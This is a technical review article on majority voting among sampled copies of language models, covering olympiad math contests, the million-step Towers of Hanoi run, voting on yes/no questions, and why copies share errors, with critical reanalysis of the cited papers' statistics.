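By 2025 the standard problem sets had become easy for strong models. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where it scored 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Using fifteen answers removed four-fifths of the errors, but raised the score by only 1.6 points because just two were left to gain. Loo concluded that this gain makes fifteen times the tokens hard to justify, which is fair as a matter of cost.

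Loo also tested the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 250 questions. On HotpotQA, where a model has to combine facts from several documents, using twenty answers raised accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at around ten answers and fell slightly beyond fifteen. Loo attributes the drop to stray wrong solutions on problems the model can already solve. A few wrong solutions could hardly change a majority vote when most are right, but Loo had a second model read all the solutions and pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. The drop may come from that model having more text to sort through, or from chance.

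Results for newer models are mixed. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini got most of their gain from the first five answers, while DeepSeek-v3.2, already at 98%, had almost no room to improve. Claude Opus 4.5 became less accurate with voting because it lost 23% of the easy problems. If the votes were counted correctly, many of its copies must often have given the same wrong answer to problems that looked easy. The paper recommends testing voting on one's own model and questions before relying on it.

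### Fifty olympiad problems in five hours

The third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 3) was a harder test. Contestants' programs had five hours on a single graphics processor to solve 50 problems of up to International Mathematical Olympiad level. Each answer was a whole number from 0 to 99,999. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports 23 experiments that used the contest, most of them on GPT-OSS-120B, the larger counterpart of GPT-OSS-20B.

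In the basic setup, eight copies worked on each problem with the same prompt at temperature 1.0, and each could write and run Python code. If four copies agreed on an answer, the program cancelled the rest, since no other answer could then get more than four votes. The final count only approximated majority voting, because it gave extra weight to copies whose token probabilities showed more confidence. Over 21 runs, this setup solved an average of 39.3 problems, with a range of 34 to 42 and a standard deviation of 1.7.

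Nitarach then tried to make the copies' errors less alike by giving them different prompts. One prompt was to start with small cases and look for a pattern, another was to work backwards from the constraints, and a third was to classify the problem and recall the standard techniques for its type.

| Prompts given to the eight copies | Problems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|
| All original | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
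| 5 original, 1 of each other kind | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each kind | 38 |
| All small cases | 37 |
| All work backwards | 39 |
| All classify | 36 |
| All "write code first" | 41, 38 and 34 |

These results are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance. Each mixture ran once, and repeated runs of an unchanged setup differ by a point or two. The three mixtures average 39.3, the same as the baseline, but with so few runs, a true gain or loss of up to about two points could easily go unnoticed. The code-first prompt scored 41 on its first run, which looked like an improvement, but then scored 38 and 34.

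The experiment does make a large benefit from varied prompts unlikely. Nitarach suggests that sampling at a high temperature already supplies most of the useful variety, and that the alternative prompts are weaker, since none beat the original on average when all eight copies used the same prompt. One test of the first explanation used temperature 0.5, where the copies vary less by chance and different prompts should therefore have more to add. But an equal mixture of prompts scored 36 and the original prompt alone scored 38, again in single runs.

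The result matches what Wang, Chen and colleagues found on programming tasks. In both cases, variety is more useful to a system that checks its candidates. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for writing olympiad proofs that tells its models to follow different strategies, such as proving lemmas first or searching for counterexamples. A panel of models then scores and criticises every proof, and the system revises the best ones in later rounds. The search ends when the whole panel accepts a proof or after eight rounds. A good proof can survive this process even if only one attempt produces it.

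### Thirty-two small copies against eight

Nitarach also entered the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Three copies solved an average of 28.3 problems and eight copies solved an average of 31.0, each over three runs. Thirty-two copies solved only 26. Three copies of the larger model solved 36 in one run with a more elaborate prompt.

The proposed explanation for the fall at 32 copies is the time limit. The program had about 340 seconds per problem however many copies it ran, so each of 32 copies sharing one processor got much less done than each of eight would have. Nitarach reports that single-attempt accuracy dropped from 61% to 52%.

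That explanation is plausible, but the two percentages are not independent evidence for it. Nitarach calculated them from the contest scores, by finding the single-copy accuracy that would produce each score if all 50 problems were equally hard. A lower score therefore gives a lower accuracy, whatever caused it. The estimates also depend on the assumption of equal difficulty. Under that assumption, the large model's single-copy accuracy is 69%, but a model that always solved the same 39 problems and never the other 11 would get nearly the same score with an accuracy of 78%.

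The fall is also uncertain, because the 32-copy setup ran only once. The three runs with eight copies scored 35, 28 and 30, and one of the runs with three copies also scored 26. The difference between the models is clearer. With eight copies each, the larger model solved eight more problems, and no number of small copies that fitted into the time limit came close to closing that gap. The small copies also don't save much compute, because both models use only part of their weights for each token, 5.1 billion parameters in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller.

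### A correlation estimate that can give only one value

To explain why varied prompts did not help, Nitarach argues that the copies' errors were hardly correlated in the first place. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation on each problem. If v of the N votes on a problem are right, and p̂ = v/N, the estimate is

ρ̂ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p̂²] / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Nitarach could calculate this for 19 problems across four models, and all 19 values were negative. The average for the seven problems with at least seven votes was −0.122, so there seems to be no shared error for varied prompts to remove.

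The formula would have given negative values for any model. Replacing v by Np̂ turns the first term into p̂(Np̂ − 1)/(N − 1), and the numerator becomes

[p̂(Np̂ − 1) − (N − 1)p̂²] / (N − 1) = −p̂(1 − p̂)/(N − 1)

Dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) gives ρ̂ = −1/(N − 1), which depends only on the number of votes, N, and not on how many are right. It is −0.5 for three votes, −0.25 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, matching values in the paper. The paper's other values, −0.167 and −0.100, are what the formula gives for seven and eleven votes. Nitarach noticed that −0.5 is the lowest value possible with three votes, but the formula also fixes the value for every other number of votes.

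The minus sign appears because the formula compares each vote with an average that includes it. Suppose five of eight votes are right, or 62.5%. Setting aside one right vote leaves four right out of seven, or 57%, so right votes seem to make other right votes slightly less likely. The figure of −0.122 reflects the number of votes and doesn't measure how the copies err.

The method also has to leave out the problems on which the copies agree most, those that all of them got right or all of them got wrong, because the formula then divides by zero.

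Fresh samples on one fixed problem are independent, so even a sound estimate of their correlation on that problem should be near zero. The correlation across a whole test reflects shared errors, and it was 0.46 for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025.

The 21 baseline scores suggest that the contest was similar. If all 50 problems had been equally hard, with a 79% chance of being solved in each run, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9, but it was actually 1.7. Scores vary less when the same problems are solved or missed run after run, and this spread implies a correlation of about 0.65 between the results of two eight-copy runs on the same problem.

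### The missing six points

The contest's hosts ran GPT-OSS-120B many times on each of the 50 problems and counted the problems that it answered correctly at least once. The count was about 45.5 with 20 attempts per problem (margin of error 43 to 48) and about 49 with 100 attempts.

Nitarach writes that this 45.5 is six points above the best voting score, 42, and calls the gap selection loss, meaning right answers that were available but that the vote did not choose. The gap is actually 3.5 points. The 45.5 is about six points above the average score, 39.3, which is the better comparison because 45.5 is also an average, while 42 was the highest of 21 runs.

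Not all of the six points are selection loss, however. The hosts counted right answers among 20 attempts, but the vote used eight, which will include a right answer less often. The 45.5 also refers to the competition's private problems, and the 39.3 may come from different ones. A fair measurement would check how often the same eight attempts used in the vote included a right answer.

Some right answers were almost certainly present but outvoted, though, because blind guessing can't explain many hits among 100,000 possible answers. Nitarach attributes the loss to a more common wrong answer beating the right one, which conflicts with the paper's earlier claim that wrong answers scatter over many values. If they always scattered, two or three right votes out of eight would usually win, as 17 out of 85 did on Problem 13. Where the right answer came up several times and still lost, multiple copies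 must have agreed on the same wrong answer.

Other contestants ran into the same obstacle. Nakago (2026), a competitor from Sakana AI, said in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that the bottleneck of the whole contest was choosing the right answer once a model had produced it. The top prize required 47 correct answers. By the hosts' count, an open model could reach that score in 20 attempts if someone picked out the right answers, but no team reached it. Nakago points out that the best chance on the hardest problems is to take an answer from the first few copies and move on, because waiting for a majority would only make the wrong answer more certain.

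## Voting at every step of a million-step task

In the olympiad contest, each program voted once per problem, on the final answer to a long piece of reasoning. Another approach is to split a long task into small steps and vote on each one, to catch mistakes before they affect the next step. The strongest case for voting among copies comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used this approach. Copies of a small model made 1,048,575 moves in a row without a mistake.

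### One move per copy

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Researchers at Apple found that leading models could usually write out the full list of moves for five or six disks, but failed almost completely with a few more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which require at least 1,048,575 moves.

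Each copy had to choose a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the copy should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The copy replied with its move and the resulting position, which a program pasted into the prompts for the next step.

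The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering. In a trial on randomly chosen steps, it was wrong 0.22% of the time. At that rate, using one copy per step would produce about 2,300 mistakes over the whole puzzle.

### The lead-by-k rule

Meyerson and colleagues kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, rather than fixing the number of votes in advance. With k = 3, three matching answers at the start settle a step, but a two-to-one split requires more votes.

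To see how reliable this is, suppose a copy gives the right answer with probability p and one particular wrong answer with probability 1 − p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as its mirror image, whatever w is. Since all the sequences pair off like this, the right answer is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and its chance of winning is

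1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If p is the same on every step, the chance of getting all s steps right is this number multiplied by itself s times:

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The formula is cautious in one respect, because it gives all the wrong votes to a single answer instead of splitting them among several.

For a model that is right 99% of the time, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. If the winning answer must lead by k = 3 votes, the vote is wrong on about one step in 970,000, and the chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake is about 34%. With k = 4, the vote is wrong on one step in 96 million and the chance rises to 99%, while the number of samples increases by only about a third. Each further increase of one in k allows a task 99 times as long at the same reliability.

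With GPT-4.1-mini's measured error rate, the formula gives a 0.6% chance of a perfect run at k = 2 and a 98.9% chance at k = 3. Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3, which takes just over three votes per step on average.

This works only if the copies vote after each small step. If each copy made 1,000 moves before voting, at 99% accuracy per move, only about one copy in 23,000 would get them all right, and finding several matching correct lists of moves would take a very large number of samples.

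### What weaker models would need

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* gives cost estimates, made before the full run, for solving the puzzle with different models. The estimates are based on API prices and a target of a 95% chance of a perfect run.

| Model | Wrong answers per step (%) | k needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22 | 3 | $3,500 |
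| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.6 | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4 | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 35.7 | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | none | – |

GPT-OSS-20B made sixteen times as many mistakes as GPT-4.1-mini and so needed more votes, but its price was low enough that reaching the same reliability on this task would still cost less. The researchers chose GPT-4.1-mini over it only because they found OpenAI's service more reliable than the one hosting GPT-OSS-20B. Llama-3.2-3B got every sampled step wrong, so no number of copies would help.

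The projections for the models in between are less reliable because they apply each model's average accuracy to every step. If GPT-4.1-nano's 36% error rate came from almost always failing on about a third of the steps, voting would be useless.

### One step on which most copies are wrong

A single such step is enough to ruin the result. Suppose copies are right 99% of the time on every step except one, where 40% give the right answer and 60% give the same wrong one. In the formula for a single step, (1 − p)/p is then 1.5 for that step, so raising it to a higher power makes the right answer less likely to win.

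| Lead needed (k) | Right answer wins the bad step (%) | Perfect run with the bad step (%) | Perfect run without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.9 | 7.8 | 34 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 99 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 11.6 | more than 99.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.7 | more than 99.9 |

Raising k from 3 to 4 still helps, because it removes so many chance mistakes on the other million steps. After that, a larger k only makes failure more certain. This is an extreme case of the voting limit, because the whole run fails if the most common answer is wrong on a single step.

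The trial could not have ruled out such a step, because its random sample of 10,000 steps had only about a 1% chance of including any particular step of the puzzle. In two separate runs over that sample, GPT-4.1-mini got no step wrong in both runs, as one would expect if its errors were independent.

The full run is much better evidence. Three votes per step were enough to finish without a mistake, so GPT-4.1-mini probably had no step on which it strongly favoured a wrong answer. This is less surprising than it may seem for so many steps, because every step applies the same two-part strategy to a different arrangement of the disks.

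### Discarding suspect answers

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that looked suspicious before counting the votes, either because they were longer than 750 tokens or because they were in the wrong format, such as a position that did not contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. The program then sampled a replacement for each discarded answer.

A copy that makes a mistake early in its reasoning tends to give a long answer. On step 539,011, one copy treated disk 2 as movable even though it was underneath disk 1. It therefore found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit then in force. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

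Long answers were so rare that removing them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did more to reduce shared errors. If every step were equally hard, the first two votes should both be wrong on no more than one or two steps in the whole puzzle. The researchers found many more such steps when they accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Discarding both kinds of answer eliminated some of these shared errors.

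Discarding malformed answers requires no answer key. If the wrong answers to a step are malformed more often than the right ones, this filtering can make the right answer the most common one, which extra votes cannot do. It can't help when a wrong answer looks normal.

### The step that took 18 votes

On step 10,241, some copies made the same mistake. The third peg held eleven disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top, and disk 13 stood alone on the middle peg. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. These copies mistook disk 14 for the top disk on the third peg and moved disk 13 there. Their answers were well formed, with all 20 disks present, so they passed the filter. It took 18 votes for the right answer to get three ahead.

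The wrong votes were split between two answers that contained the same illegal move. The rule compared the resulting position as well as the move, and the two answers counted as different only because some copies wrote disk 13 at the beginning of the peg's list and others at the end. If the right answer and these two received all 18 votes, a lead of three means that the right answer had between eight and ten of them, and so did the wrong move. Counting moves alone would not have produced a winner at that point, and might have chosen the wrong move earlier.

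When Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples afterwards, the right answer's lead kept growing. They could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest, but suggested rewording the prompt on those steps so that the copies do not all start from the same confusing text.

### A shorter puzzle on which the vote fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same lead-by-3 vote on a different puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers face each other in a row with one empty cell between them, and the player must swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is only 195 for n = 13. As in the Hanoi experiment, each copy received the strategy and had to give one move and the resulting position.

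With OpenAI's o4-mini and n = 11, voting raised the share of perfect runs from 14% to 76%. With n = 12 voting succeeded 16% of the time, and with n = 13 it never did. Once n reached 12, o4-mini's error rate on Checkers Jumping was above 50% on a few steps, though it was close to zero on most. Pushkin and Abbé conclude that extra votes would not help on those few steps. The length of the puzzle was not the problem, since on Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks the model's error rate was at most 8% on any step.

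Most of these errors came from copying the position rather than choosing the move. On the hardest steps, o4-mini tended to drop one checker from a long row of identical red ones, so the board it wrote was too short. The experiment is an incomplete test of Meyerson and colleagues' method because Pushkin and Abbé's version of the vote did not discard malformed answers. A filter that counted the checkers, like the one that counted the disks, would have caught a board with one missing. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that filtering can deal with errors the model makes confidently, but they did not test filtering on these errors.

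Their own remedy is to have each copy write out the next eight moves instead of one when the first votes on a step disagree. Some copies start from the current position and others from the one before it, and the program counts what they all predict for the current step. With n = 13, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%, using nearly five times as many tokens.

Results from GPT-5.2 help explain the improvement. On its hardest step with n = 15, it was right 50% of the time when it started at that step, 74% when it started one step earlier, and 100% when it started two steps earlier. The model could make the move, but the prompt for that step often caused errors. More votes on the same prompt could not have revealed this. Changing the starting point corrected a specific shared error here, whereas varied prompts made no clear difference in competition mathematics.

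### When nobody supplies the steps

Cognizant, where most of the Hanoi researchers work, describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan" in its summary, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025). People had already chosen a strategy and divided the task into steps that the model could nearly always get right, which is the part of the work that is hardest to put to a vote. The plan was also simple enough to write as a short computer program. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how reliably models can carry out many steps, not to find a solution to the puzzle.

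In a preliminary experiment, copies of GPT-4.1-mini decided for themselves how to divide up the task of multiplying two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Some copies proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and others voted for the best proposal. The system then split each part again, down to a fixed depth. Copies also voted on the answers to the smallest parts and on each combined result. Accuracy reached 100% on the five-digit problems and 95% on the six-digit ones as the number of votes needed to win increased.

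This shows that people do not always have to supply the steps. But the standard methods for long multiplication appear many times in any model's training data, so most copies were likely to favour a workable way to split up the problem. On an unfamiliar task, most copies might favour a bad plan, and a vote would then select it just as reliably.

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to business tasks such as processing financial documents. In their system, developed at the AI company Lyzr, a planner divides each task into small actions, and several different models vote on each action. They report a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability, which is the ratio between a 5% error rate and 3.4 errors per million, the Six Sigma target for manufacturing quality. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that the models' errors are independent and that each model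 is right more than half the time on every action. For actions that fail this condition, they recommend dividing the action further or using a more capable model. But the votes alone can't identify those actions, because the models can agree on a wrong answer as strongly as on a right one.

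## Voting on questions whose answers cannot easily be checked, and where shared errors come from

A program can check a puzzle move or a formal proof, but few programs can check a historical claim, a common-sense judgement or a forecast. On such questions, people may have little evidence that an answer is right except how strongly the copies agree. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) concluded from tests that combining many answers does not make models more accurate on these questions.

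### Five ways to combine yes/no answers

The study tested five open models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3-4B to Qwen3-235B, on four sets of two-choice questions. BoolQ asks about facts, Com2Sense asks whether a short scenario makes sense, and Predict-the-Future asks about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The study took 100 questions from each of these and 35 yes/no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level academic questions. Each model answered every question 25 times at temperature 0.7 and 25 times at temperature 1.0. The prompt asked for the answer alone.

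They combined the answers in five ways:

- majority voting;
- taking the answer with the highest confidence, as stated by the model on a scale from 0 to 100;
- weighting each vote by its stated confidence;
- weighting each vote by how popular the model predicted that answer would be;
- choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one with more votes than the voters predicted.

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the surprisingly popular rule in 2017 for human crowds in which most people are wrong. Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Eighty wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the group to agree. The other twenty know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect 80% to say yes because Philadelphia is more famous. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the rule correctly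 chooses it.

The rule depends on an informed minority that expects to be outvoted. Copies of one model include no such minority because they all have the same knowledge. A copy that votes correctly against the rest has usually just drawn a less probable answer. In this experiment, the copies also made their predictions in separate runs, without voting first, so a correct vote could not come with a better prediction.

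### Results for copies of one model

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at temperature 1.0.

| Model | BoolQ, one copy | BoolQ, 25 copies | HLE, one copy | HLE, 25 copies | Future events, one copy | Future events, 25 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 | 61.0 | 27.3 | 28.7 | 52.6 | 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.0 | 79.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 11.7 | 8.7 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
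| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 | 77.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 | 69.9 | 21.4 | 20.2 | 51.8 | 52.1 |

Majority voting made little difference in most cases. The largest gain was six points, for GPT-OSS-20B on BoolQ. With 100 questions, each voting score has a margin of error of about eight to ten points, so the experiment rules out large, general gains but could easily miss small ones.

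The other rules were no more reliable. Weighting votes by predicted popularity raised Gemma's BoolQ score to 69.9% but cut GPT-OSS-20B's to 66.9%. The surprisingly popular rule scored within about two points of the plain vote on BoolQ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write in an appendix that this rule brings large gains on HLE, but in their tables no model gains more than five points (about two questions) over the plain vote.

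On future events, every score is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call this the clearest negative test, because combining answers should have helped if the models had hidden knowledge of the outcomes. But if one copy of a model has no useful information about an event, the other 24 copies don't have any either.

The table leaves out the Com2Sense results because a scoring mistake seems more likely than a real effect. One copy of GPT-OSS-120B scored 65% on average, but the vote among 25 copies scored only 41%. This is possible only if copies averaged at least 40% accuracy on the questions that the vote got wrong. With votes that close, the leading answer would often change from one batch of 25 to the next, but on Com2Sense it changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases. Two other models show similar drops.

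Across all four sets, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the leading answer in 2.9% of the 1,575 model-question pairs. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues take this as evidence that temperature does not make the copies' errors independent. But a low rate is expected when a model answers in one word, because temperature does not change which token is most probable. The rate was 0.4% for Gemma, which does not reason before answering, and 6.6% for GPT-OSS-20B, which does.

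### Pooling the five models on an exam chosen to defeat models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the answers of all five models, for 125 votes per question. Again, none of the five rules was consistently better than the others. On HLE, the pooled accuracy was 5.7% (two of 35 questions), while flipping a coin would score about 50%.

The way the exam's creators chose the questions explains much of this. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it, and that the organisers rejected questions that the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and 2,500 of these entered the public exam after expert review. A yes/no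 question has only one wrong answer, so it could pass this filter only if the models agreed on that answer. The 35 questions were therefore selected for shared errors, and the score on them gives little evidence of how common such errors are elsewhere.

The filter explains only part of the result. If the screening models had guessed wrong by chance, other models should get about half of these questions right. The five models did much worse, so they probably tend towards the same wrong answers as the screening models, unless the official answers are wrong.

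Some of the official answers are wrong. A question with a wrong official answer can pass the filter because the models' correct answers don't match it. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine all 2,500 questions. The experts confirmed 668, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. On questions whose wording or official answer they changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and the other models gained 30 to 40 points. Experts made the final decisions, but they used models' answers as supporting evidence, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give. It is unclear how many of the 35 yes/no questions have a wrong official answer. On any that do, models that answer correctly are marked wrong and appear to share an error.

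Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried reversing the surprisingly popular rule, and the reversed rule scored 80% on HLE. They infer that the rule's signal is negatively correlated with the truth on this exam. But if models nearly always get a set of yes/no questions wrong, reversing almost any rule will score well. Reversing the pooled answers that scored 5.7% would give 94%.

### Why voting works in mathematics

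Voting clearly helps in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute this to verifiers, programs that filter out wrong answers, but majority voting uses no verifier. In the original self-consistency experiments and in Komiyama and colleagues' measurements on AIME, the researchers counted the models' answers and used the official answers only to score the result.

Systems that do use a verifier keep sampling until a solution passes a check, such as a set of software tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that imperfect tests sometimes accept a wrong solution, and that further sampling cannot make the tests stricter.

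A more likely reason that voting succeeds in mathematics is that wrong answers scatter, as the original self-consistency paper suggested. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data on mathematics seem at first to count against this. They sampled 200 answers to each of 128 problems from MATH and 128 from AIME, and examined the problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. On these problems, the most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of wrong answers on MATH and 20% to 63% on AIME, depending on the model.

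But these figures cover only problems on which the vote failed, which for MATH were between 4% and 26% of the total. A vote is most likely to fail when many of the wrong answers are the same, so wrong answers should agree more often on these problems than on the rest. The figures do not measure how much wrong answers vary on problems where the vote succeeded.

Yes/no questions are also a hard case for voting, because wrong votes cannot scatter across several answers. They all go to the same one, so the right answer cannot win with a minority of the votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes/no questions the most favourable setting, and reason that if voting fails there, it is unlikely to work elsewhere. But their results are weaker evidence about questions with many possible answers, such as a name, a date or a number, because wrong votes can scatter there.

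### Errors that one model keeps repeating

When most copies give the same wrong answer, the simplest explanation is that the model prefers that answer, so independent samples keep producing it. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether something else also makes the copies agree more than this preference predicts. They ran five open models on GPQA and AIME questions, four times per question, with 32 votes per run. For each run in which the vote was wrong, they estimated the model's preferences from the other runs and simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulated votes agreed about as much as the real ones did for every model on both sets of questions, so the model's preference was enough to explain the shared errors.

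Zhang and colleagues found a gap only in older data from the GPT-4.1 family, which Ding collected for *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) with the help of a graduate computer science course. Independent votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The 53 participants wrote their own prompts, so the model's preferences could differ between participants' runs. In their analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing for this variation more than accounted for the gap on AIME. Differences between prompts had the same effect in Fortuna and Bertalanič's Fermi experiments.

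A model still favors a wrong answer to some questions when the prompt changes. Ding counted a model as confidently wrong on a question if at least 80% of its 50 answers were the same and no more than 30% were right. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested the question, though each question had only two or three testers on average. Ding also notes that a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or have a wrong official answer.

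Larger models do not necessarily repeat fewer errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for questions on which a model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on trivia and science questions. In larger models, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors, leaving a smaller share that voting could correct. Some of the repeated errors could come from mistakes in the official answers, which larger models would not fix.

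### Training data and response habits

A model could prefer a wrong answer because of a misconception common in its training data, but the evidence for this is indirect. Tan and colleagues list it as one possible cause, along with biases from later training, and call for controlled experiments to determine the cause.

Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on how often different models make the same errors. When more than one model got a MATH problem wrong in Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' experiment, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. In Tan and colleagues' data, however, Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made in every sample. If widespread misconceptions caused most repeated errors, models from different developers should share more errors than this. But the Llama model is five times as large and may simply have learned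 more of the answers, and the test counts only errors that both models make in every sample.

Models can also agree for reasons unrelated to the content of a question. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and, after each string, asked models to choose A, B, C or D, none of which was correct. They compared pairs of different models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The highest value was about 0.35. For two models that use all four letters equally often, this would mean agreeing about 51% of the time instead of 25%.

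Kappa corrects for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so a high value means that two models tended to respond in the same way to the same strings. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that correlated answers come from shared tendencies in the models' weights and not from shared knowledge. The test shows that models can agree without any relevant knowledge. It doesn't rule out training data as the source of the shared tendencies, because models could learn them from the same text. It also doesn't measure how many errors on real questions come from these tendencies.

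Ding tested whether the order of multiple-choice options affects a single model's answers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each answered 48 GPQA questions with the four options in the original order and in two shuffled orders, with 50 samples each time. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. So when all the copies get the options in the same order, some of their agreement comes from the options' positions.

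### Training that narrows a model's answers

Many models receive further training after learning from text, and this can reduce the variety of their answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

The literature review in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a recurring fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over its options. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that trained models solved only about 85% of the problems they could previously solve. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that a score for the variety of a Qwen2.5 model's solutions to GSM8K problems fell from 0.59 to 0.38 after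 standard training.

Losing variety does not always make a model worse. A model may stop using three of its four methods for a problem and still reach the right answer every time. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that entropy can fall because training removed mistakes, unnecessary wording or useful alternative solutions, and that the overall figure cannot show which of these it removed.

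Training's effect on voting depends on which answers it makes more likely. In the earlier example, a copy was right 90% of the time on 70 easy questions and 20% of the time on 30 hard ones. Suppose training only makes the model's most common answer to each question more likely, until these figures become 100% and 0%. A single copy then gives the answer a vote would have chosen, so it scores 70%, which is the voting limit, and extra copies add nothing. The 30 shared errors remain, and copies no longer get any of those questions right by chance.

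Training with a reliable checker can do better, because it rewards a correct answer even if a wrong one is more common. Some researchers do without a checker and reward whatever answer wins the model's own vote. *JURY-RL* (2026) found that, in a small Qwen3 model, this quickly made one answer dominant for each problem. When that answer is wrong, training turns a mistake that most copies make into one that nearly all of them make. *JURY-RL* instead proposes rewarding the winning answer only if a formal proof supports it, and this kept the number of different answers high.

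### Agreement as a sign of confidence

In the 70/30 example, where one copy is right 69% of the time, a unanimous answer from nine copies is right 87% of the time. Agreement is informative here, since nine-copy votes overall are right only 70.5% of the time. But nine independent voters with the same 69% accuracy would be right in 99.9% of the cases where they all agreed. Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence because they are sometimes unanimous on the hard questions too.

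Ding measured how informative agreement is on GPQA. The table gives three of the models and prompts, with 50 samples per question.

| Model and prompt | Votes with at least 80% agreement (%) | Of those, wrong (%) | All votes, wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct answer | 59 | 39 | 48 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning first | 59 | 28 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 77 | 48 | 52 |

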